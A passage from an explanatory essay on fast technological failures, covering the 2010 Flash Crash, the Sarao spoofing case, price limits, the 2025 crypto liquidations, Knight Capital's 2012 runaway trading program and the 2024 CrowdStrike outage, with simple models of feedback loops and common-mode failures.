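Tying sales to volume is normally cautious, because heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy and the market can absorb a bigger order. On 6 May, much of the volume came from traders reselling contracts they had just bought, and the program could not distinguish that from new demand.

The program sold contracts to fast traders, who did not want to keep them and resold them. Each resale added to the volume. A minute later the program measured the higher volume and sold more, which gave the fast traders more to resell and continued the loop.

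A simple model shows when sales in such a loop keep growing. Suppose that trading unconnected with the program comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each minute the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so it starts by selling 900. Each contract it sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. The volume is then 10,000 + 900m, and the program sells 9 per cent of that in the next minute. Its sales settle at 900/(1 − 0.09m) a minute, which is the formula for the size of a cascade with 0.09m in place of k. If m is 1, the program sells 989 contracts a minute. If m is 5, it sells 1,636, and if m is 10, it sells 9,000. Once m exceeds about 11, sales grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts or somebody stops it.

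Nobody has published a value of m for that afternoon, but we can estimate how much trading sped up overall. On the three previous days, about 99 E-mini contracts changed hands each second, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. At that rate, the program would have sold 533 contracts a minute and taken about two hours and 20 minutes to complete the order. Instead, it sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 and a half minutes before the pause. If it kept to its 9 per cent of volume, the market was trading at nearly five times the usual rate. Worried investors would have caused some of that increase even without Waddell & Reed's order.

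The figure of 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds is also less conclusive than it seems, because high-frequency traders always buy and sell far more than they keep. They accounted for about half the volume during those seconds, compared with a third on the previous days, but their share over the whole of 6 May was 29 per cent.

The program's sales after the pause are a more serious problem for the regulators' account. The program sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. Heavy selling by this program therefore can't have been enough on its own to make the price collapse. The number of buyers also mattered, and the regulators' account explains why the program sold so fast better than it explains why the buyers left and came back.

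### The part the fast traders played

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the holdings of high-frequency traders, an obvious suspect, moved with prices in almost the same way while prices were falling on 6 May as they had on the three days before the crash. This relationship, measured second by second, did change among the slower intermediaries, the 189 or so accounts that also bought and sold all day but traded much less often.

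The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower intermediaries never more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed the sale. During the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building up holdings bought. Most of these extra contracts went to traders who could hold more, probably because they were selling shares at the same time.

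High-frequency traders can worsen a crash without changing how they trade. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell sharply as they sold. Even on calm days, they tended to trade just ahead of a price change. When the lowest asking price was about to rise, they made 58 per cent of the purchases that used up the last 100 contracts on offer at the old price, compared with their usual 34 per cent. Such trading speeds up a price change that is already under way, which has little effect when there are plenty of offers at the next price but a large effect when there are hardly any.

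The study covers only completed trades, so it cannot show who cancelled their offers to buy. The disappearance of those offers is the part of the crash that most needs explaining. The study also does not independently support the official account, because the regulators relied in part on an early version of its analysis and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

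In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes his method. A program placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the lowest asking price. Other traders could see them, but buyers would take the cheaper offers first. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Traders who thought the orders were real would sell because they expected the price to fall, and Sarao could profit from the price movement.

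Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a separate civil case, he agreed to pay more than 38 million dollars. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) says he admitted that his program ran for over four hours on 6 May and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between 170 million and just over 200 million dollars and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his help in catching other market cheats.

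Sarao was guilty, but the court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, not that he had caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the complete order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found that imbalances at prices as far from the current one as Sarao's orders were had almost no relationship with later price movements. They concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, but they could not rule out that some programs were watching for such imbalances and left the market because of them.

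The timing also fits poorly with the prosecution's account. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 14:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and removing a false sell order should have eased the pressure on the price. According to CFTC (2015), he used the program on more than 400 trading days, and the crash happened on only one of them. So he at most made an already fragile market somewhat more fragile.

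### Disconnected markets

In a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, subtitled *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen look instead at the links between markets and argue that arbitrage broke down. Normally someone selling many E-minis in Chicago also reaches buyers of SPY and of individual shares, because arbitrageurs buy the E-minis and sell in the other markets. Menkveld (2017) says in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that if the arbitrageurs stop, a large seller reaches only the buyers in his own market.

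Shortly before the crash, the prices quoted for the same share on different exchanges began to differ by unusual amounts, and the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that at the widest point a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1 per cent less than buyers were offering for SPY, though both track the S&P 500. A gap that large should not last when so many programs are built to profit from it. He and Menkveld estimate that Waddell & Reed lost between 98.6 and 229.8 million dollars by selling into a market cut off from the others.

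This helps explain what the official account leaves out. A seller who can reach only some of the usual buyers can push the price down a long way, and once the connection returns, prices can recover while he is still selling. The E-mini also recovered more slowly than SPY, as one would expect if the program was still selling only the E-mini. But Menkveld and Yueshen don't explain why the arbitrageurs stopped, and they describe their evidence as "suggestive". Menkveld hopes that differences between exchanges could serve as an early warning. These differences appeared only seconds before prices crashed, which is enough time for a program to react but not for a person, and a warning sign picked out after one crash may give many false alarms.

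Bad data may have been one reason for the breakdown. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, so old prices were mixed in with new ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Arbitrageurs who could not tell what SPY was worth would have had good reason to stop trading. If this explanation is right, the labels may have brought the buyers back rather than the five-second pause, or both may have been necessary. But the delays may have been just a result of the frantic trading, and the three researchers call their hypothesis "preliminary and tenuous".

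The explanations are mostly compatible. A very large order, sold at a rate that rose with volume, could have reached a market where fast traders would hold only small positions and arbitrage had stopped. The evidence is strongest for Waddell & Reed's part, since the order is on record and was far larger than any other, and much weaker for any particular reason why the buyers left.

### Smaller and faster crashes

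Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 price jumps and drops that occurred between 2006 and 2011. These were far smaller than the Flash Crash, but numerous enough to study for patterns. Each consisted of at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction. The sizes of events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law. The fit became worse as the researchers included shorter events, with most of the change at around human reaction times. The researchers think the events mark a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

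In Johnson and colleagues' model of crowding, N traders choose among 2^(m+1) strategies that respond to the last m price movements. If there are many more strategies than traders, the traders act more or less independently, their orders mostly cancel out, and the typical price swing grows with the square root of N. If there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders use the same one and act together, so the swing grows in proportion to N. For 10,000 traders with 16 strategies (m = 3), the model gives a typical swing of 1,440 units or more, compared with about 100 when strategies are plentiful. Johnson and colleagues argue that very fast programs must be simple, so they have few strategies to choose from.

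This predicts more crashes at shorter timescales, which is what they found, but it doesn't show that crowding caused any particular crash. They could not see who was trading, and they say other explanations may fit.

A single large order is a simpler explanation for sudden price moves. Henrichs and colleagues cite their group's earlier study, which found that 60 per cent of such events in data from 2007 and 2008 began with one order big enough to cause a large price jump by itself. They found a similar pattern in 2014 and 2021, when many events included one jump about as large as the whole event. These events clustered just after the official opening and closing of trading, when offers are usually scarce. The price did not recover immediately after most of them, although Johnson and colleagues' two illustrations both show a quick recovery.

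Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame mini flash crashes on trading rules. US shares trade on many exchanges, and a regulation stops traders from accepting a worse price on one exchange while another displays a better one. But it protects only the best price on each exchange. With an "intermarket sweep order", a trader can take the best prices everywhere while also trading at much worse prices on a single exchange. The result can look like a crash even if no program has reacted to another.

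Whether fast traders calm or worsen such events seems to depend on how many companies' shares move at once. Jonathan Brogaard and five colleagues studied this in *High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), with Nasdaq data that identify high-frequency firms' trades. They counted a ten-second price change as extreme if it was among the largest 0.1 per cent. On average, fast traders steadied prices during these movements by buying as others sold and selling as others bought. But when several companies' shares moved sharply at once, fast traders traded in the same direction as the movement and took more liquidity than they supplied. An intermediary can offset a loss on one company's shares against many others, but not when they are all falling. Data mostly on single-company events would therefore give too favourable a picture of how fast traders behave in a crash like that of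 6 May.

### Price limits after 2010

The stock market had a circuit breaker in 2010, but it triggered only if the Dow Jones index fell at least 10 per cent, and the Dow stopped just short of that. No mechanism halted trading in an individual share across all the exchanges. Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a pause for any share whose price moved too far. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if their price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes that year.

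A pause of this kind starts only after a bad trade has happened. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace it with "limit up-limit down", which blocks the trade. During most of the day, shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If Accenture has been trading at $40, nobody can buy it for less than $38, let alone for one cent. If the offers stay at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The exchanges also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent it stops for the day. These market-wide halts were triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

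Menkveld and Yueshen's argument implies that limits on individual shares can do harm by cutting the connections that normally bring in buyers. This happened on 24 August 2015, when US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. With so many shares paused, arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds that held them were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. A market-wide circuit breaker can also hasten selling as prices approach its trigger, which was one reason China abandoned its own after four days in January 2016. Ananth Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, also found that fragmented trading helped explain the extreme prices of 2010. He expected the reforms to reduce such disruptions but not to rule out another crash with a different trigger.

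### Forced sales in cryptocurrency, October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common price limits, and many let customers trade with large amounts of borrowed money. On 10 October 2025 US President Donald Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell. Within 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed more than 19 billion dollars' worth of positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. It thought the true total was probably higher, because some exchanges did not report every closure.

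A trader who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 can hold $10,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls by 10 per cent, the $1,000 is gone, so the exchange's program sells the bitcoin shortly before that point to protect the loan. The sale lowers the price, which brings other borrowers to the point where the program sells their bitcoin too. If each fall of 1 per cent forces sales that lower the price by another 0.9 per cent, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 10 per cent, by the same formula as before.

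This loop is more direct than the one in 2010. Waddell & Reed's program sold without regard to price, and a minimum price would have stopped it. The exchanges' programs sold because the price had fallen, and waiting would have risked losses on the loans. Some exchanges ran short of the funds they kept for such losses and also closed the positions of traders who had bet correctly on a fall. As a result, some traders lost the protection they had bought against such an event.

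Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own exchange's prices to value the tokens that customers had put up as collateral, so a shortage of buyers there made some customers appear unable to cover their loans, and Binance's programs sold their holdings. Binance later paid about 283 million dollars in compensation and changed how it calculated those values. Bitcoin regained only part of its loss over the next few days. The tariff threat had given its owners a reason to sell that was unrelated to the programs, whereas US shares in 2010 had fallen without any such news.

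## Knight Capital's runaway trading program of 2012

On 1 August 2012, a program at the American trading firm Knight Capital spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars and came close to bankruptcy, but trading in the stock market as a whole was fairly ordinary that day. The most detailed account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

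### How old code came back into use

Knight was a market maker, a firm that earns money by standing ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, and it also carried out orders for other brokers. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, a router called SMARS, divided customers' orders among exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and one exchange had only 300 on offer, SMARS could send an order for 300 there and orders for the rest elsewhere.

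The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight had to change SMARS to take part. Gandel (2012) points out in *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* that the scheme had won approval only a month before its launch on 1 August. Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. The programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. They intended the flag to switch on the new code once the old code was gone.

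By then Power Peg had a latent fault. It had originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the SMARS code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, but this made no difference for seven years because nothing switched it on.

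Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now switched on the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it switched on Power Peg.

Missing one server was an ordinary mistake, and it would have done far less damage without the earlier decisions. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the mistake could not have activated it. If the programmers had chosen a new flag, the eighth server would probably have mishandled some orders without starting Power Peg. If its count of filled shares had still worked, Power Peg would have filled each order in an outdated way and then stopped. This fits Cook's view that an accident needs several faults at once, though a second technician with a checklist could have prevented this one in a few minutes.

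### Forty-five minutes

After the market opened at 9:30, Power Peg handled 212 small customer orders. SMARS sent millions of orders to fill them and made about 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. That is nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, and about 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

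Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its own trading had moved many prices against it. In 37 companies, the share price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Its final loss was about 7 per cent of the combined positions.

Knight had received a warning before the failure. From about 8:01, some customers' orders for trading before the official opening triggered automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Ninety-seven of these emails went to a group of Knight's staff before 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Even a careful reader might have missed the danger, because Power Peg had been out of use for nine years. But an engineer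 who investigated the error would have had well over an hour to find the eighth server.

Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account took in trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring program sent no automatic alerts, did not display the account's $2 million limit, and showed late and inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so at that rate they would have passed the limit in the first second.

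The technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a reasonable guess because that code was the latest change. But Power Peg was still on those servers, and without the new code, the flag switched it on there too. If SMARS shared orders evenly among its servers, Power Peg went from receiving one in eight flagged orders to receiving all of them. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear rule on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, although disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the losses even before anyone understood the cause.

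### Fast, but hardly a cascade

A failure is fast if harm builds up before people can respond, whether or not the failure spreads from one part of a system to another. The Flash Crash was both fast and a cascade. Knight's failure was also fast, but almost all the damage came from one program repeating the same mistake.

One way to tell a runaway program from a cascade is by what happens after the first faulty part stops. Knight's unwanted orders ended when Knight stopped sending them. In Ohio, power lines kept tripping long after the first three were out of service, because each loss had overloaded others. Power Peg kept sending orders because it lacked a count that should have made it stop, and it would have continued whether or not anyone else reacted. Waddell & Reed's program, by contrast, had a feedback loop in which it sold more as trading volume rose.

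Whether a failure is merely fast or also cascading affects how much damage a delay does. Knight lost about $170,000 a second on average. At a steady rate, stopping after five minutes would have cost about $51 million and stopping after ten minutes about $102 million, so doubling the delay doubles the loss. (The real rate probably varied, partly because of the attempted repair.) In a cascade where each failure causes two more within a minute, the fifth minute brings 32 new failures and the tenth brings 1,024. Someone who intervenes late in a fast failure can therefore still save a good part of what is left, while in a cascade there may be nothing left to save.

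Knight's trades affected other traders, but there is no sign that they made other firms' systems fail. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that among the shares in which Knight built up large positions, those it bought rose by about 4 per cent and those it sold fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal, and for more than a week large investors paid more to trade these shares.

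### Why the market held

At 12:45 that day the Dow Jones index was up about 0.25 per cent, according to WGBH (2012). One likely reason the index moved so little is that Knight mistakenly bought some companies' shares and sold others', so across the whole market its purchases exceeded its sales by only about 350 million dollars.

A Chinese case shows that one firm's mistaken orders can move a whole market when they all go one way. On 16 August 2013 a program error at Everbright Securities, a broker, sent out orders to buy 23.4 billion yuan's worth of shares. FintecDaily's *两场官司六年缠斗* (2026) reports that only 7.27 billion yuan's worth (about 1.2 billion dollars at the time) went through, but the main Shanghai index jumped 5.96 per cent. Those purchases were less than a fifth of Knight's combined positions, so the size of Knight's positions alone does not explain why the US market stayed calm.

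Knight also had rivals that could take over its work. It told customers to send their orders elsewhere, according to a newspaper report that WGBH quoted. Shifting load in this way brought down the servers in Google's example, but there is no sign that it overloaded Knight's rivals.

The limits on individual shares probably helped less than officials suggested. Two days later, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said in a statement that the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash had reduced the impact (SEC, 2012). But they stopped trading in very few of the 154 companies. Daily Maverick (2012) named five, and Financial Advisor's *Knight market making unit had technical issue in early swings* reported at least six. The breakers reacted to large moves within five minutes, so a price could drift a long way in 45 minutes without triggering one. An institutional trader at the exchange told Financial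 Advisor that exchange staff had also stepped in and caught most of the price swings very quickly.

Schapiro also credited the rules on which trades an exchange may cancel. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the exchange identified irregular trading in 140 companies' shares but cancelled trades in only six. Shares in Wizzard Software, one of the companies affected, reached $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. Knight had to honour almost all its other trades, so it bore the loss it had caused. If the exchange had cancelled all the trades, Knight would have escaped most of that loss, but firms that had already resold shares bought from Knight would have had to find replacements.

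Knight then began to fail more slowly, and this second failure, unlike the first, fed on itself. The loss used up much of Knight's capital, which made customers and trading partners doubt that it would survive. As they withdrew, Knight lost business and cash, which gave others more reason to leave. Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days (Associated Press, *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*, 2013). Knight Capital Group admitted in a 2012 notice that the loss of confidence would have threatened its ability to operate without immediate action.

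This loop took days, so people had time to break it. On 6 August a group of investors put 400 million dollars into Knight in return for preferred stock convertible into about 73 per cent of its ordinary shares, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). The rescue came five days after 1 August, so it cannot explain why the market was calm that day. It may have prevented further losses among the firms that dealt with Knight, but how bad those losses would have been is uncertain. Knight said that its broker subsidiaries had met their capital requirements throughout, while the SEC's order refers to "significant net capital problems".

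Knight did not fully recover after the rescue. Gandel (2012) reported in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* that trading on Knight Match, the firm's system for high-frequency traders, fell by 44 per cent in August. In July 2013 Knight merged with Getco, one of the rivals that had helped rescue it.

### Checks before an order leaves

Less than two years earlier, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) described a hypothetical accident much like this one, in which a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The document introduced the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange.

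The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

Knight had several checks, but most examined orders before they reached the SMARS router, where the fault was. No check compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. A very simple check of this kind could block the next order if customers had asked for 1,000 shares and SMARS had already bought 1,000. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically stop orders, and the program its managers watched could report trades only after they had happened.

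In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send out mistaken orders. In his certificate for 2012, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error he had not noticed.

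In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost in the failure, so it probably gave other brokers less reason to improve their controls than the loss did.

Checks on single orders would have done little against Power Peg, and only a check on the total could have caught the error reliably. Its trades averaged about 100 shares each, which is not a suspicious size for an order. Knight did block prices more than 9.5 per cent away from the market's best, but this check did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212.

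A limit on the total must still leave room for normal business. A limit of 2 million dollars might suit one account, but it would soon stop a firm that handled a tenth of US share trading. Even a high limit would have helped Knight, though. With a limit of 500 million dollars, its program would have run for nearly three and a half minutes at its average rate and lost about 35 million dollars, which Knight could have survived.

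Pre-trade checks are much less useful when no single firm has made a mistake. Waddell & Reed wanted to sell its 75,000 contracts in 2010 and could afford to. The rule covers securities, not futures such as the E-mini, but there would have been no obvious reason for a similar check on futures to block the order. A check on outgoing orders also can't make buyers stay in a falling market. If many firms reach their limits at the same time, the checks will remove more buyers, much as the trading firms' own pauses did during the Flash Crash.

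The checks also depend on the people who set and maintain them. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, lists firms' common failings, including setting unreasonable capital limits and using outside vendors' checks without understanding how they work. If many brokers bought the same tool, a defect in it could leave all of them unprotected at once.

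## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file that accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The computers crashed together because they ran the same program and received the same file. No computer passed the failure on to another, so this was a common-mode failure rather than a cascade, although at least one airline then suffered a cascade of its own.

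### Twenty-one inputs, twenty values

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of intrusion. Between new versions of the program, CrowdStrike sends out data files that describe suspicious behaviour, so that Falcon can look for new kinds of attack without a change to its code. (Falcon also includes machine-learning models, but these files are separate from them.)

In February 2024, a new version of Falcon added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that collected them supplied only 20.

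The mismatch did no harm for almost five months. A data file gives a pattern for each input, and the pattern can be a wildcard, which matches anything. CrowdStrike used a wildcard for the 21st input both in its automated tests and in the files it sent to customers in March and April, so Falcon never had to read that input.

The 19 July file contained a real pattern for the 21st input. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, Falcon read past the end of a list of 20 memory addresses to get a 21st. The number in that position did not point to valid memory, and trying to use it caused a crash. When this error occurs in an ordinary program, Windows closes the program and keeps running. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls memory and hardware for everything else, and the same error there stops the whole computer.

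CrowdStrike checked the file before release with a tool that compared it with the feature's definition, which listed 21 inputs, and the file passed. The tool that staff used to write the patterns relied on the same definition, so the check could not catch an error in it. Loading the file on a single test computer would almost certainly have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike had run such a test in March with other patterns, and it released the July file partly because the earlier ones had worked.

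### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal at 05:27. Seventy-eight minutes is a respectable time for people to notice a problem, find its cause and prepare a correction. But if 8.5 million computers received the file in that time, an average of about 1,800 received it each second. Computers that were offline for the full 78 minutes were not affected.

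The corrected file could help only a computer that stayed on long enough to download it. Falcon keeps its data files on the computer's disk, and its kernel component loads early in start-up to catch malicious programs that also start early. A crashed computer could therefore restart, load the faulty file again and crash before the corrected one arrived. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to connect a network cable before restarting, because a computer gets online considerably faster by cable than over Wi-Fi.

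If the computer still crashed, somebody had to remove the file by hand. Computers encrypted with BitLocker, a Windows feature that protects data on a stolen machine, could also require a recovery key. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers this way would take more than two million hours. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers connected to its service was about 99 per cent of its earlier level, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

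### Less than 1 per cent of Windows machines

The 8.5 million computers made up less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). If the crashes had been spread randomly, an office with a hundred computers would have lost about one, and the person who used it could have borrowed a colleague's. But Falcon's customers are mostly organisations, many of which run critical services, and an organisation that buys a security program has good reason to install it on all its computers. The crashes therefore disabled a large share of the computers at some airlines and hospitals, while most offices were unaffected.

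A flight also depends on several systems at once, and losing any one of them can keep the aircraft on the ground. The outage affected the systems airlines use to check in passengers and to calculate an aircraft's weight and balance, and United and American had intermittent trouble communicating with crews in the air.

Hospitals lost services too. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) drew on scans of US hospitals' internet-facing systems that the researchers were already running to look for signs of ransomware attacks. Of 2,232 hospitals using the same brand of health-records software, 759 had disruptions immediately after the update. The researchers identified 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 of them dealt directly with patient care, such as access to medical scans and fetal monitoring. Most disruptions ended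 within six hours, but some lasted more than two days.

The figure of 759 may be somewhat too high. One of the two scanning methods counted any sufficiently unusual drop in the number of responding machines, and a few hospitals would probably have had such a drop on an ordinary day. The other method, which tested connections to health records, provides a clearer comparison. It found 128 outages on 19 July, against an average of six a day over the previous two weeks.

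### Delta's missing crews

More than half of Delta Air Lines' computer systems ran on Windows, according to KQED's *Why Is Delta Air Lines Still Struggling to Recover* (2024). Staff had to repair and restart each affected system by hand, then get the applications working together again. The program that assigns pilots and flight attendants to flights was one of the hardest to restart.

By the time that program was running, it had a large backlog. Every cancelled flight changes a crew's plans, and Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said one of the airline's crew-tracking tools could not process so many changes. Skift's *Delta’s Meltdown Enters Day 4 After IT Outage* reported that the airline was having trouble locating its crews. An aircraft without a crew cannot leave, so Delta had to cancel more flights, which created more changes for the program to process. Delays also used up the hours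 that crews could legally work. KQED describes a flight from Denver that Delta delayed three times and then cancelled because the pilots had reached the end of their permitted shift by the time it left the gate.

This positive feedback kept the disruption going after the computers began to recover. CrowdStrike withdrew the file early on Friday 19 July, but according to CIO Dive, Delta cancelled 32 per cent of its flights that day and 36 per cent on the Sunday.

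The disruption was worse because Delta had sold more than 90 per cent of its seats that weekend. Suppose an airline runs 100 flights a day, each with 90 passengers in 100 seats. If it cancels 30 flights, 2,700 people need new seats, but the other 70 flights have only 700 free. About one displaced passenger in four can travel that day, and the rest compete for seats with the next day's displaced passengers. Like the power lines in Ohio, Delta's remaining flights had too little spare capacity to take on the shifted load.

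Delta did not return to normal until 25 July, four days after most other large airlines had nearly recovered (Fortune, 2024). It cancelled about 7,000 flights, compared with about 1,500 at United, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). The disruption affected 1.3 million customers and cost Delta $500 million, according to Shepardson's *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026).

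The faulty file started the trouble at both airlines, so it cannot explain why Delta's lasted so much longer. Problems with a crew-scheduling system had also prolonged a breakdown at Southwest Airlines in December 2022, which began with a winter storm and led the airline to cancel nearly 17,000 flights. This suggests crew scheduling is a weak point that many kinds of trigger can expose. The US government closed its inquiry into Delta without a penalty. Delta and CrowdStrike have sued each other, and both cases were still pending in June 2026.

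### How a shared defect defeats backups

If a server and its backup are each down one day in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both are down on the same day once in a million days. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of each server's failures come from a cause that hits both, such as a faulty security file. The shared cause brings down both servers with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The remaining failures coincide with probability (0.9 × 0.001)², which is less than one in a million. Both servers are therefore down about one day in 10,000, roughly a hundred times as often as with independent failures.

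A second backup hardly helps if it shares the same weakness. If failures were independent, it would reduce the risk of losing everything on any given day to one in a billion, but with the shared cause the risk stays at about one in 10,000. Making every server twice as reliable only halves that risk, while cutting the shared portion of failures from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowers it to about one in 91,000.

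The more reliable the servers are, the smaller the share of failures with a common cause needs to be to do serious damage. If each server has a failure probability of 0.001, the risk of losing both doubles when one failure in a thousand has a common cause. That share is hard to estimate in advance, because a company that has never received a bad update will find no shared failures in its records. Anything else the server and its backup have in common, including an AI model, can also make them fail together.

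### One product or several

An organisation could protect itself by using different security products on different computers. Suppose each supplier has a 1 per cent chance per year of sending out a file that crashes all its customers' computers. An organisation with one supplier has a 1 per cent chance of losing every computer. If it divides its computers equally between two suppliers, the chance of losing them all falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance of losing half rises to about 2 per cent. The average number of computers lost is the same either way, so using two suppliers reduces the expected harm only if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half.

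Whether using two security products makes a company safer depends on how it divides them among its computers. If Delta had protected its crew scheduling with one product and its check-in desks with another, a mistake by either supplier could have stopped its flights. The airline would do better to put one product on a server and a different one on the backup that can replace it.

Diversity between companies did help in July 2024. Southwest and Alaska Airlines did not use CrowdStrike and cancelled relatively few flights, so some travellers could still get home. Apple and Linux computers were also unaffected.

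There are still good reasons to use one product. It is cheaper to buy and manage, and a second product brings flaws of its own, any of which might let an intruder in. CrowdStrike collects information from tens of thousands of organisations, so it can use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the others, and it says that it has to respond fast enough to keep up with attackers. This argument for speed is strong when an attack is already spreading. It is much weaker for the file of 19 July, a routine update meant to gather data on techniques that attackers might use, which could have waited a few hours with little added risk.

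Staged release keeps most of the advantages of a single product. The supplier sends an update to a small group of computers first, watches for problems, and then extends it to successively larger groups, or "rings". If the first ring had contained 1 per cent of the computers, the July file would have crashed about 85,000 of them, and CrowdStrike could have stopped there. The drawback is that each later ring would have received the update some hours late.

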